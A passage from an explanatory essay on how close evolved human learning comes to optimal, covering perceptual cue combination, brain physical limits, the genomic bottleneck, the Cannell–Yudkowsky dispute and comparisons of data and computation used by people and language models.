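The best-known evidence for near-optimal inference comes from studies of perception. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. A computer simulated the ridge, so the researchers could blur its visible height with random noise and make it look taller or shorter than it felt.

If each sense gives an unbiased estimate with independent errors, the best combination is a weighted average in which each sense's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. The error of the combined estimate is then

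σ_both = √(σ_sight² × σ_touch² / (σ_sight² + σ_touch²))

The table applies this to thresholds like those in the experiment, where the threshold is the smallest height difference people could reliably detect, as a percentage of the ridge's height. In the middle row, the two senses are equally good.

| Visual noise | Sight alone | Touch alone | Best combination | Best weight for sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
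| None | 4% | 8.5% | 3.6% | 82% |
| Intermediate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 50% |
| Greatest | 20% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 15% |

People's thresholds were close to these predictions, and their weights matched too. Ernst and Banks inferred the weights from whether people followed sight or touch when the two disagreed. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge appeared.

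When one sense is much better than the other, the best combination is barely better than the good sense alone, so the test is strongest when the two are similar. The calculation takes the errors of each sense as given, just as the comparison of the fly's H1 neuron with its photoreceptors takes the photoreceptors' noise as given. The calculation therefore shows that people lose little information when they combine the senses, but not that the senses themselves are near a physical limit.

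### Departures from the ideal in perception

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed a large literature and found departures from the ideal in virtually every class of perceptual task. In several experiments on combining cues, people did no better with two cues than with one. In others, they combined the cues but gave one too much weight. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport such results because they usually expect the ideal pattern.

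Averages can also hide individual errors. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who judged which way a striped pattern tilted. In 57 of 68 sessions, the participant favoured one answer significantly more than the other. In such tasks, different people favour different answers, so the group average can look nearly unbiased.

People lose more sensory information when choices are more complicated. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose among several possible answers. Most of the information their senses registered did not reach the decision stage.

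These losses can occur even when people weigh evidence in the right way, because they may carry out the calculation imprecisely, as *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out. *Noise in Cognition* describes a task in which people combined several uncertain cues to choose a category. Random errors in combining the cues accounted for almost all of the difference between their performance and the ideal. If this holds more widely, many errors come from the brain's limited precision, and a better strategy alone would not remove them.

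Explicit reasoning often produces more systematic errors than perception does. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts the near-optimal results from perception with classic experiments in which people guessed a stranger's occupation from a description and ignored how common each occupation was. Suppose a description fits 90% of librarians and 10% of farmers, but there are 20 times as many farmers. For every 10 librarians there are 200 farmers, so the description fits 9 librarians and 20 farmers. The stranger is more likely to be a farmer, although many people would say librarian.

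Rahnev and Denison conclude that general claims about whether perception is optimal are meaningless. The best response depends on how noisy the signals are, how likely each answer is beforehand, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A person who rarely reports a faint light may be using the evidence poorly, or may dislike reporting a light that was not there, because that feels like lying.

### Why there is no usable ideal for open-ended learning

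Ernst and Banks could calculate the best possible performance because their task involved one quantity and two sources of information with measurable errors. A child learning a language or a scientist looking for a new theory does not start with a short list of possible answers. Nobody can say how likely each answer was beforehand, or how much each mistake will matter decades later.

When an animal is still learning a task, even a simple one, how well it seems to perform can depend on the period over which researchers count its rewards. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* found that trained rats balanced speed and accuracy in a way that earned rewards at nearly the highest possible rate. While they were learning, however, they responded too slowly to maximise their immediate rewards. The paper argues that the slow responses helped the rats learn faster and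 earn more later.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mathematical ideal for general prediction, a predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program of K bits describes the true probabilities of a sequence of yes-or-no events, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to no more than about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence is. For a 100-bit program, the total is at most 35.

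No computer can run this method exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever produce an answer. A program's length also depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little when there is a lot of data, but it can matter a lot when data are scarce, which is when fast learning is most useful.

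The computational bound can therefore be far below the statistical one. If a patient might have any combination of 30 conditions, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Checking them all at 1,000 per second would take 12 days. A practical learner has to take shortcuts, and nobody has shown which shortcuts are best for the variety of problems people face. So near-optimal use of sight and touch is weak evidence about how close people come to the limit when they learn something new.

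### What the body allows

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and around 65% in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). Larger brains need more energy and longer connections. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries signals from one nerve cell to another, doubles its energy use but raises its signal speed by only about 40%. So as brains get bigger, either the wiring takes up a larger share of the volume or signals take longer to arrive. Babies' heads also have to fit through the birth canal.

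Thinner axons would save space, but noise limits how thin they can be. An axon carries signals by opening channels in its membrane, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. One stray channel makes little difference in a thick axon, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, it can trigger a false signal, which makes the axon too noisy to use. The brain's thinnest axons are close to this size and probably produce about six false signals per second, while slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

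Neurons are also slow. They can fire at most about 1,000 times per second, so a decision that takes half a second can include no more than a few hundred sequential steps, although billions of cells can work at once. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that heat explains much of this slowness. He estimates that speeding up a brain about a thousandfold would raise its heat output from 10 watts to around 10,000. He also calculates that a lifetime of sensory input, once compressed, would roughly fill the storage capacity of the brain's connections.

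Some of the brain's components fit the third condition because they operate close to a noise limit. But efficient components do not guarantee efficient learning, just as a computer with excellent chips can run a poor program. Researchers can calculate the optimal diameter of an axon, but nobody knows the best way to change the connections between neurons after an experience.

Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns instead.

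### How quickly the human brain grew

On the fourth condition, small evolutionary steps clearly greatly increased human brain size. Three million years ago, human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, and the modern average is about 1,350. At 25 years per generation, the brain tripled in about 120,000 generations, an average increase of 0.0009% per generation.

This is faster than most changes in the fossil record, but only about a fifth of the rate that Nilsson and Pelger assumed in their deliberately pessimistic model of eye evolution. If brain size varies by about 10% between individuals and half of that variation is heritable, their formula requires only very weak selection, with parents' brains averaging about 0.0002 standard deviations larger than the population mean.

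Chance alone probably could not have produced the increase in human ancestors' brain size. With an effective population size of 10,000, drift would typically have moved the average by about 2.4 standard deviations over this period, whereas the actual increase was about 11. Guppies bred for brain size changed far faster than human ancestors did, so a shortage of useful mutations probably does not explain the slow average pace. The benefits of a larger brain may have only slightly exceeded the disadvantages, or selection may have favoured larger brains in some periods and not in others.

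### A scaled-up primate brain

Human brains became large without a new kind of tissue. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. In related work by Jon Kaas and colleagues, described in Scientific American, an owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons. In rodents, a doubling of brain mass brings only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons get larger. A rodent would need a brain of about 45 kilograms to have 100 billion neurons.

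Primates had thus evolved a way of building brains that could grow without much loss of neuron density. Later increases in brain size could add neurons almost in proportion, through many small changes, each potentially useful.

Human learning depends on more than the number of neurons. *Brain Efficiency* puts the human neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) at about 20 billion neurons and the long-finned pilot whale's at 37 billion. Connections also matter. In two 2009 studies reported by Scientific American, people with more direct communication between brain areas did better on tests of intelligence or working memory, although one study included only 29 people.

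### How much the genome can specify

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain, a restriction he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits.

Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is more than 500,000 times the capacity of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a factor of a million or more.

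The genome must instead encode rules that generate the wiring as the brain grows. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes these rules as compact developmental programs, which experience then refines. A rule such as "connect to the nearest cells of type B" takes few bits to encode, no matter how many cells follow it. Rules for learning can be equally short. One of the simplest strengthens a connection whenever the cells at both ends are active together.

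Only about a tenth of the human genome shows clear signs that selection preserves its sequence. That tenth holds roughly 640 million bits, or 80 megabytes, for the entire body. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single DNA letters, and about half of those changes arose on the human side. If a tenth of these fell in functional DNA, fewer than two million single-letter changes separate human learning from that of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, along with some insertions, deletions and duplications. Most of all these changes probably had little effect on the brain.

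Zador also argued that evolution must have put much of the necessary structure into the rules for building the brain, because many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. On this view, an animal that seems to learn quickly may need little experience because it inherited useful assumptions, not because it has an especially good learning rule.

#### Experiments with artificial networks

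Researchers have tested whether so little information is enough by imitating the bottleneck in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a method in which a small "genomic" network generates all the connection strengths of a larger one. In experiments by Zador and colleagues, this compressed the description of the larger network by orders of magnitude. Without any training of its own, the larger network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one.

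*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied a similar method to networks with internal memory. The tasks were to judge whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and whether a later signal matched an earlier one. The networks generated through the bottleneck performed as well as directly trained ones, and their connections were far more compressible.

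Both experiments compressed the connections, whereas *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) compressed the learning rules. Giving every connection its own rule would require about a million rules for 1,000 fully connected neurons. The researchers instead gave each neuron a few settings and derived each connection's rule from the two neurons it joined, so the network needed only a few thousand settings. In mazes that changed from one test to the next, networks with these compact rules sometimes learned as well as or better than networks with a separate rule for every connection.

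Good learning rules can therefore be short enough for a genome to encode. But these networks were tiny compared with a brain, and the researchers chose the tasks and the general form of the rules, so the results can't show how good the brain's own rules are.

### Easy to refine, or too recent to have been refined

A short learning rule that works at any brain size would be relatively easy for evolution to refine. Such a rule would have few settings, so each mutation could have a noticeable effect, and selection could improve the rule in small animals long before large brains existed. The basic ways in which neurons strengthen and weaken their connections are hundreds of millions of years old. Many of the species that had them also had larger effective populations than humans do, so selection could act on smaller improvements. On this view, human ancestors inherited a well-refined rule and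 mainly added neurons.

The opposite view is that the large human brain is too new for selection to have refined it. Brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago, or 12,000 generations. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, a new variant with a 1% advantage takes about 2,000 generations to spread to nearly everyone, but one with a 0.1% advantage takes about 20,000. Settings that suited a brain a third of the size may not be best for a modern one, especially when it must also learn language and skills that take years to master.

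Each view may be right about a different part of the brain. The rules for changing individual connections are ancient and may be close to the best of their kind. The pattern of long-distance connections and the timing of brain development have changed more recently and are more likely to have room for improvement.

Even an old, well-refined rule could be a local peak, which evolution can't leave for a better kind of rule without first passing through worse ones. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth notes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use similar basic circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation. Scientific American presents this as a sign that the design is mature and leaves little room for improvement. But separate lineages might also arrive at the same circuits because these are the easiest to evolve. In simulations, populations of RNA settle on common shapes even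 when rarer ones would be fitter.

Comparing people with other primates could help distinguish these possibilities. If human ancestors mainly added neurons to a well-refined system, monkeys should come as close as people do to the statistical bound on simple choices, such as telling a 60% option from a 50% one. They should fall behind only when a task requires more memory or computation.

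## What evolved learning suggests about room for better machine learning

People who build learning machines don't have to fit them into a skull or limit them to one lifetime of experience. Some writers have used the record of evolution to predict how much better than a brain such machines could become. The argument that there is little room for improvement runs as follows:

1. Natural selection often brings traits close to their physical limits.
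2. Learning has been under selection for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain probably learns about as efficiently as possible.
3. Whatever limits the brain also limits machines.
4. Better learning methods therefore can't take machines far beyond the brain.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which traits one counts. Rod cells that detect single photons support it, but the typical enzyme is at least 1,000 times less efficient than diffusion allows. The second premise is uncertain because selection on general learning ability seems to be indirect and variable. The third premise holds if a trait has reached a physical limit, but not if it is only the best that biological constraints permit. A brain could learn as well as possible with slow neurons and a small energy supply and still fall far short of what physics allows.

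Even if all the premises were true, they would limit only how much better than the brain machines could become at learning. If machines now learn less efficiently than people do, they still have room to improve at least to the human level.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell defends a version of this argument in *Brain Efficiency* and in a later post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He points out that nervous systems have been evolving for half a billion years and that distant lineages reached similar solutions. Engineers tried many approaches to artificial intelligence, and the most successful, the neural network, resembles brain circuits. Networks trained on natural images even develop detectors much like those in the primary visual cortex. Cannell concludes that any dramatically better design must be rare and very hard to find.

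Evolution and engineers did not search for learning methods independently, because engineers borrowed the idea of neural networks from the brain. Evolution also could not have used a method that needed 1,000 steps in sequence to recognise a predator, however good the method was. At about 10 milliseconds per step, a brain would take 10 seconds, which is too slow. A computer chip can run 1,000 simple steps in about a microsecond. Cannell replies that chips also do most of their work in parallel, across billions of circuits, so sequential speed matters less than it seems.

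Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years. By his own inputs, AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, took about 100 times as many to match human champions. He counts 100,000 rounds of training on 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, or 4 million games at 100 positions per game. He mistakenly gives the total as 4 million positions, and so estimates that AlphaZero needed only about as many games as the professional. In the later post, he writes that AlphaZero passed human champions only after far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime.

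The correction makes people look more efficient relative to machines, which helps Cannell's case. But comparing two learners can't show how far the better one is from a limit.

Cannell claims only that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be if it ran on 10 watts, shed heat no better than a brain does, and had about 10 billion moments of experience. A machine with more power and more experience would not face the same constraints. His claim covers tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and he concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at newer ones, such as multiplying large numbers. He also leaves out the methods of reasoning that people learn from one another.

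### Yudkowsky's case for large gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human thinking is very far from the best possible. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although by a crude estimate the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations per second, less than a three-millionth of the estimate for the brain.

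Cannell answers such examples well by pointing out that board games are so simple that a small, fast network can master them, which leaves most of a large brain unused. The chess result therefore shows that brains are poorly designed for chess, but reveals little about how well they learn in general.

Yudkowsky's argument from fossils is harder to dismiss. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* but only about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans, and brain size grew steadily or even accelerated. If evolution had been approaching a limit on intelligence, each gain should have taken longer than the one before.

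He supports this with an argument about energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would have favored keeping the smaller brain and using the saved energy elsewhere in the body. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so the benefit of better thinking must still have outweighed the energy it required.

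Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection on intelligence probably strengthened over this period, which could hide some diminishing returns. The fossils also don't show how much of the gain came from better learning methods and how much from larger brains. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better methods, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. But the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so more neurons using an old learning rule might have produced much of the gain.

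Yudkowsky's other argument is that engineers can plan designs, such as freely rotating wheels, that small evolutionary steps almost never reach. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to learning. Evolution shaped human learning for the tasks of hunter-gatherers, and that learning also happened to work for algebra. Evolution has had far more time than AI companies, but it involved no deliberate test of whether a learning method developed on some tasks carries over to others. AI companies can run that test and keep the methods that pass.

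#### A dispute about energy

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring against different limits. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme complex that contains F1-ATPase. ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old, nearly all metabolism depends on it, and it wastes almost no energy. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, and general intelligence is much newer than neurons.

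Cannell checks whether computing could use a million times less energy than the brain does. If a brain handles 10¹⁴ signals between neurons per second on 10 watts, each signal uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionth of that is 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which he considers too little for a reliable signal in any ordinary computer, because such computers erase information and every erasure releases heat. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less, but he expects them to be much larger, slower or more fragile.

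Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the thermodynamic minimum, and Cannell about the best practical design. Neither figure measures how much a brain learns from each experience. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, that no one has a good way to calculate how efficient human intelligence is.

### Comparing organs with machines

Engineers and evolution have worked on many of the same problems, so comparing the results might show how good evolution usually is. In one informal set of estimates, machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as organs for the same performance. A dialysis machine, for example, draws about 170 watts on average to do the work of kidneys that may use half a watt.

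Whether biology or technology performs better can depend on the measure. Solar panels convert a larger share of sunlight than crops do, but they take far longer to produce the equivalent of what went into making them. If panels cost $1 per watt of capacity and electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price of each watt of capacity would buy 20 kilowatt-hours. Generating that much per watt takes 20,000 hours of full sun, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which makes them about 8,000 times faster on this measure.

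That calculation treats the whole price as spending on energy. If we count only the energy that factories use, a panel takes roughly a year to generate that much, which is still hundreds of times longer than the plants take. Cannell presents solar cells and photosynthesis as nearly equal in efficiency, citing 47.6% for the best research cells and 46.8% for an experiment with algae. The algae figure is many times the theoretical maximum for crops, so it probably measures something other than the share of full sunlight that the algae store.

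These comparisons also depend on when they are made. A graphics chip from 2017 performs several thousand times as many operations per joule as an ordinary processor from 2000, so the brain's advantage over computers shrank by that factor in 17 years. A large lead over machines can therefore mean that the organ is close to its physical limits or that the machines are at an early stage of development.

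Nobody has drawn up a representative list of such problems either. The research group AI Impacts began a systematic study, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, but its project page lists no results.

### How much data people and machines need

Direct comparisons of learning are more informative. Most involve language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

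*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) gives a smaller gap, with children needing about 100 million words by adolescence and models typically needing 1,000 to 10,000 times more. That range fits older models better than the ones Patel describes.

Such totals exaggerate the difference in learning efficiency, because the models learn far more facts and languages than any person does. A fairer comparison gives both learners similar amounts of text and tests the same skill. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) did this for several points of grammar, including the rules for what a pronoun can refer to. In "Mary's sister washed herself", "herself" must mean the sister. After 10 million words, models did better than chance on these rules, as four-year-olds do. After 100 million words, they were only about 75% correct, whereas children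 reach 90% by age six.

#### What children bring to the task

Children also see, touch and act, and they inherit useful assumptions. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge matters by disguising the objects in a simple video game. When people could no longer recognise ladders, enemies and keys, the time they took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also relies on prior knowledge, having already had 16 years of experience with moving objects.

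Patel doubts this explains the whole gap. People born deaf or blind miss an enormous amount of sensory data but become just as intelligent. The genome is also too small to hold a trained model. If it instead holds a good learning rule and useful assumptions, those are what machines lack.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), people often needed only one good demonstration to learn the skill a tutorial taught, but the evidence is thin because these people were the researchers themselves. Models can also pick up a new notation or programming tool from a single example in their instructions. Forethought describes this as far more efficient than training from scratch, though it still has large weaknesses.

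#### The gap in computation

People have a smaller advantage in computation than in data. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Patel estimates that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and training it on 100 trillion would take about 3 × 10²⁷.

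By these figures, models use 300 to 3,000 times as much computation as a person, but 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text. So the brain uses more than 100 times as much computation per word as a model does, although much of its activity has nothing to do with language. These figures are rough. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would narrow the gap in total computation, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten or more.

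A learner can sometimes replace data with computation. EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari video games, reached human-level scores after only two hours of play. It did so partly by learning to predict how each game would respond and then practising on its own predictions.

#### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models need less data, but this alone can't make them as efficient as people. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the prediction error of a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

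error = E + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here E is the error that no model can avoid. In a model that makes the best use of its computation, the size term contributes about 45% of the avoidable error and the data term about 55%. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1/0.55, or 1.8, times as large for the same total error. That would require about nine times less data, as Patel also found, but people need thousands of times less data than current models.

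A different training method might achieve much more. Korchinski and Favero (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied an artificial language whose sentences have several levels of structure, like the words, phrases and clauses of real sentences. The number of examples a network needs grows exponentially with the number of levels if the network predicts only tokens. If each level multiplied the requirement by ten, five levels would multiply it by 100,000. Korchinski and Favero proved that a network predicting its own internal summaries of the text needs almost the same number of examples however many levels there are.

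Real language is messier than the artificial language in the proof, so the method could save much less data in practice. The proof still shows that a large gap in data efficiency can come from the method alone. According to Forethought, nobody knows how much the data efficiency of training has improved over time, so it is unclear how much of this potential engineers have used.

### Estimates of the room beyond human learning

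Matching human learning would already be a large improvement. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far machine learning could improve beyond that point. They listed seven sources of improvement and guessed a range for each. The table gives these ranges in orders of magnitude, where one order is equivalent to using ten times as much computation in training.

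| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| **Data** | |
| More experience for a network of the brain's size | 1–5 |
| A larger share of relevant experience | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 0.5–2.5 |
| **Design and coordination** | |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 0.5–1 |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 0.5–1.5 |
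| Better communication between learners | 0.5–1 |

The data factors add up to 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude and the others to 2 to 5.5, for a total of 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they lowered the upper end to 10. They say the ranges involve a fair amount of guesswork.

Evolution's record has little bearing on the gains from more or better data, because even a perfect learning rule could not give an animal a thousand-year childhood or an ideal textbook. If evolution had found the best learning method possible in a brain, and everyone had it, the estimated room for improvement would lose only the factors for human variation and a fundamentally better method, which together account for 1 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. A machine would still be free of the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals and learning rules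 that use only local information.

#### The largest factor

The largest estimated gain comes from more experience, but that estimate has a weak basis. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but, counting one moment per second, takes in only about 10⁹ moments in 30 years. If the formula applied to brains, a smaller network with more experience could do equally well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

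This is doubtful because the formula evidently does not describe how brains learn. With N = 10¹⁴ and D = 10⁹, it gives an avoidable error of about 1.25. A network with roughly 300 million parameters reaches the same error after about 8 billion tokens, using some 50,000 times less computation. But that network would be smaller than GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that fell far short of an adult's abilities. The formula therefore can't show how much a brain would gain from more experience.

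Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best balance of size and experience might be completely different. Their underlying point still holds, because people keep learning throughout their lives and would presumably learn more in 1,000 years than in 80, though how much more is unknown.

#### Objections to the range

The published total was originally 4 to 12. A reader added up the factors and found that the upper end should be 14, so Davidson and Houlden corrected the sum but kept 10 as their limit. The same reader doubted that 14 was so extreme, because the cost of a transistor fell about a hundred-million-fold between 1969 and 2005. But that fall began from a technology far worse than anything evolution had produced, while this estimate starts from the human brain.

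Davidson and Houlden themselves object that such gains would be much larger than any on record. The computation needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell about 100-fold in three years, and they knew of no improvement that was much bigger. This comparison is also imperfect, because the GPT-2 figure measures the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while the estimate concerns how much more ability engineers could get from the same computation.

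Cannell would expect far less room for a better learning method than Yudkowsky would, but we can't use the evolutionary record to choose between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or to rule out a number outside that range. The estimate is most useful as a list of separate reasons why machines might learn better than people, most of which could hold even if evolution optimized human learning well.

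### Learning efficiency and final ability

A learner that needs far more practice than a person can still become more skilled, as AlphaZero did at Go. The same is true of image-recognition networks. According to *Brain Efficiency*, trained people given five guesses include the right label for about 95% of pictures in a standard test. It reports that by 2021 the best networks reached about 99%, after training on roughly a million labelled pictures.

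Inefficient learning is also easier to afford in a machine than in a person. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person could work on only one project at a time. A company can pay to train a model this way once, then use what the model learned in billions of conversations.

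Learning efficiency matters most where examples are scarce. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but Patel reports that millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to handle complex, open-ended tasks. Some jobs exist in only one company, so a machine would have to learn them from a single worker, as an apprentice does.

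AI systems could improve their learning efficiency by becoming expert at AI research. Forethought expects them to reach that level while still needing much more data than people, because the field has plenty of written material and ideas can be tested quickly. They could then search for learning methods that need less data. They would have few examples of new methods to learn from, which would slow them down at first, but Forethought expects them to match or exceed human learning efficiency eventually. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can fix that inefficiency.
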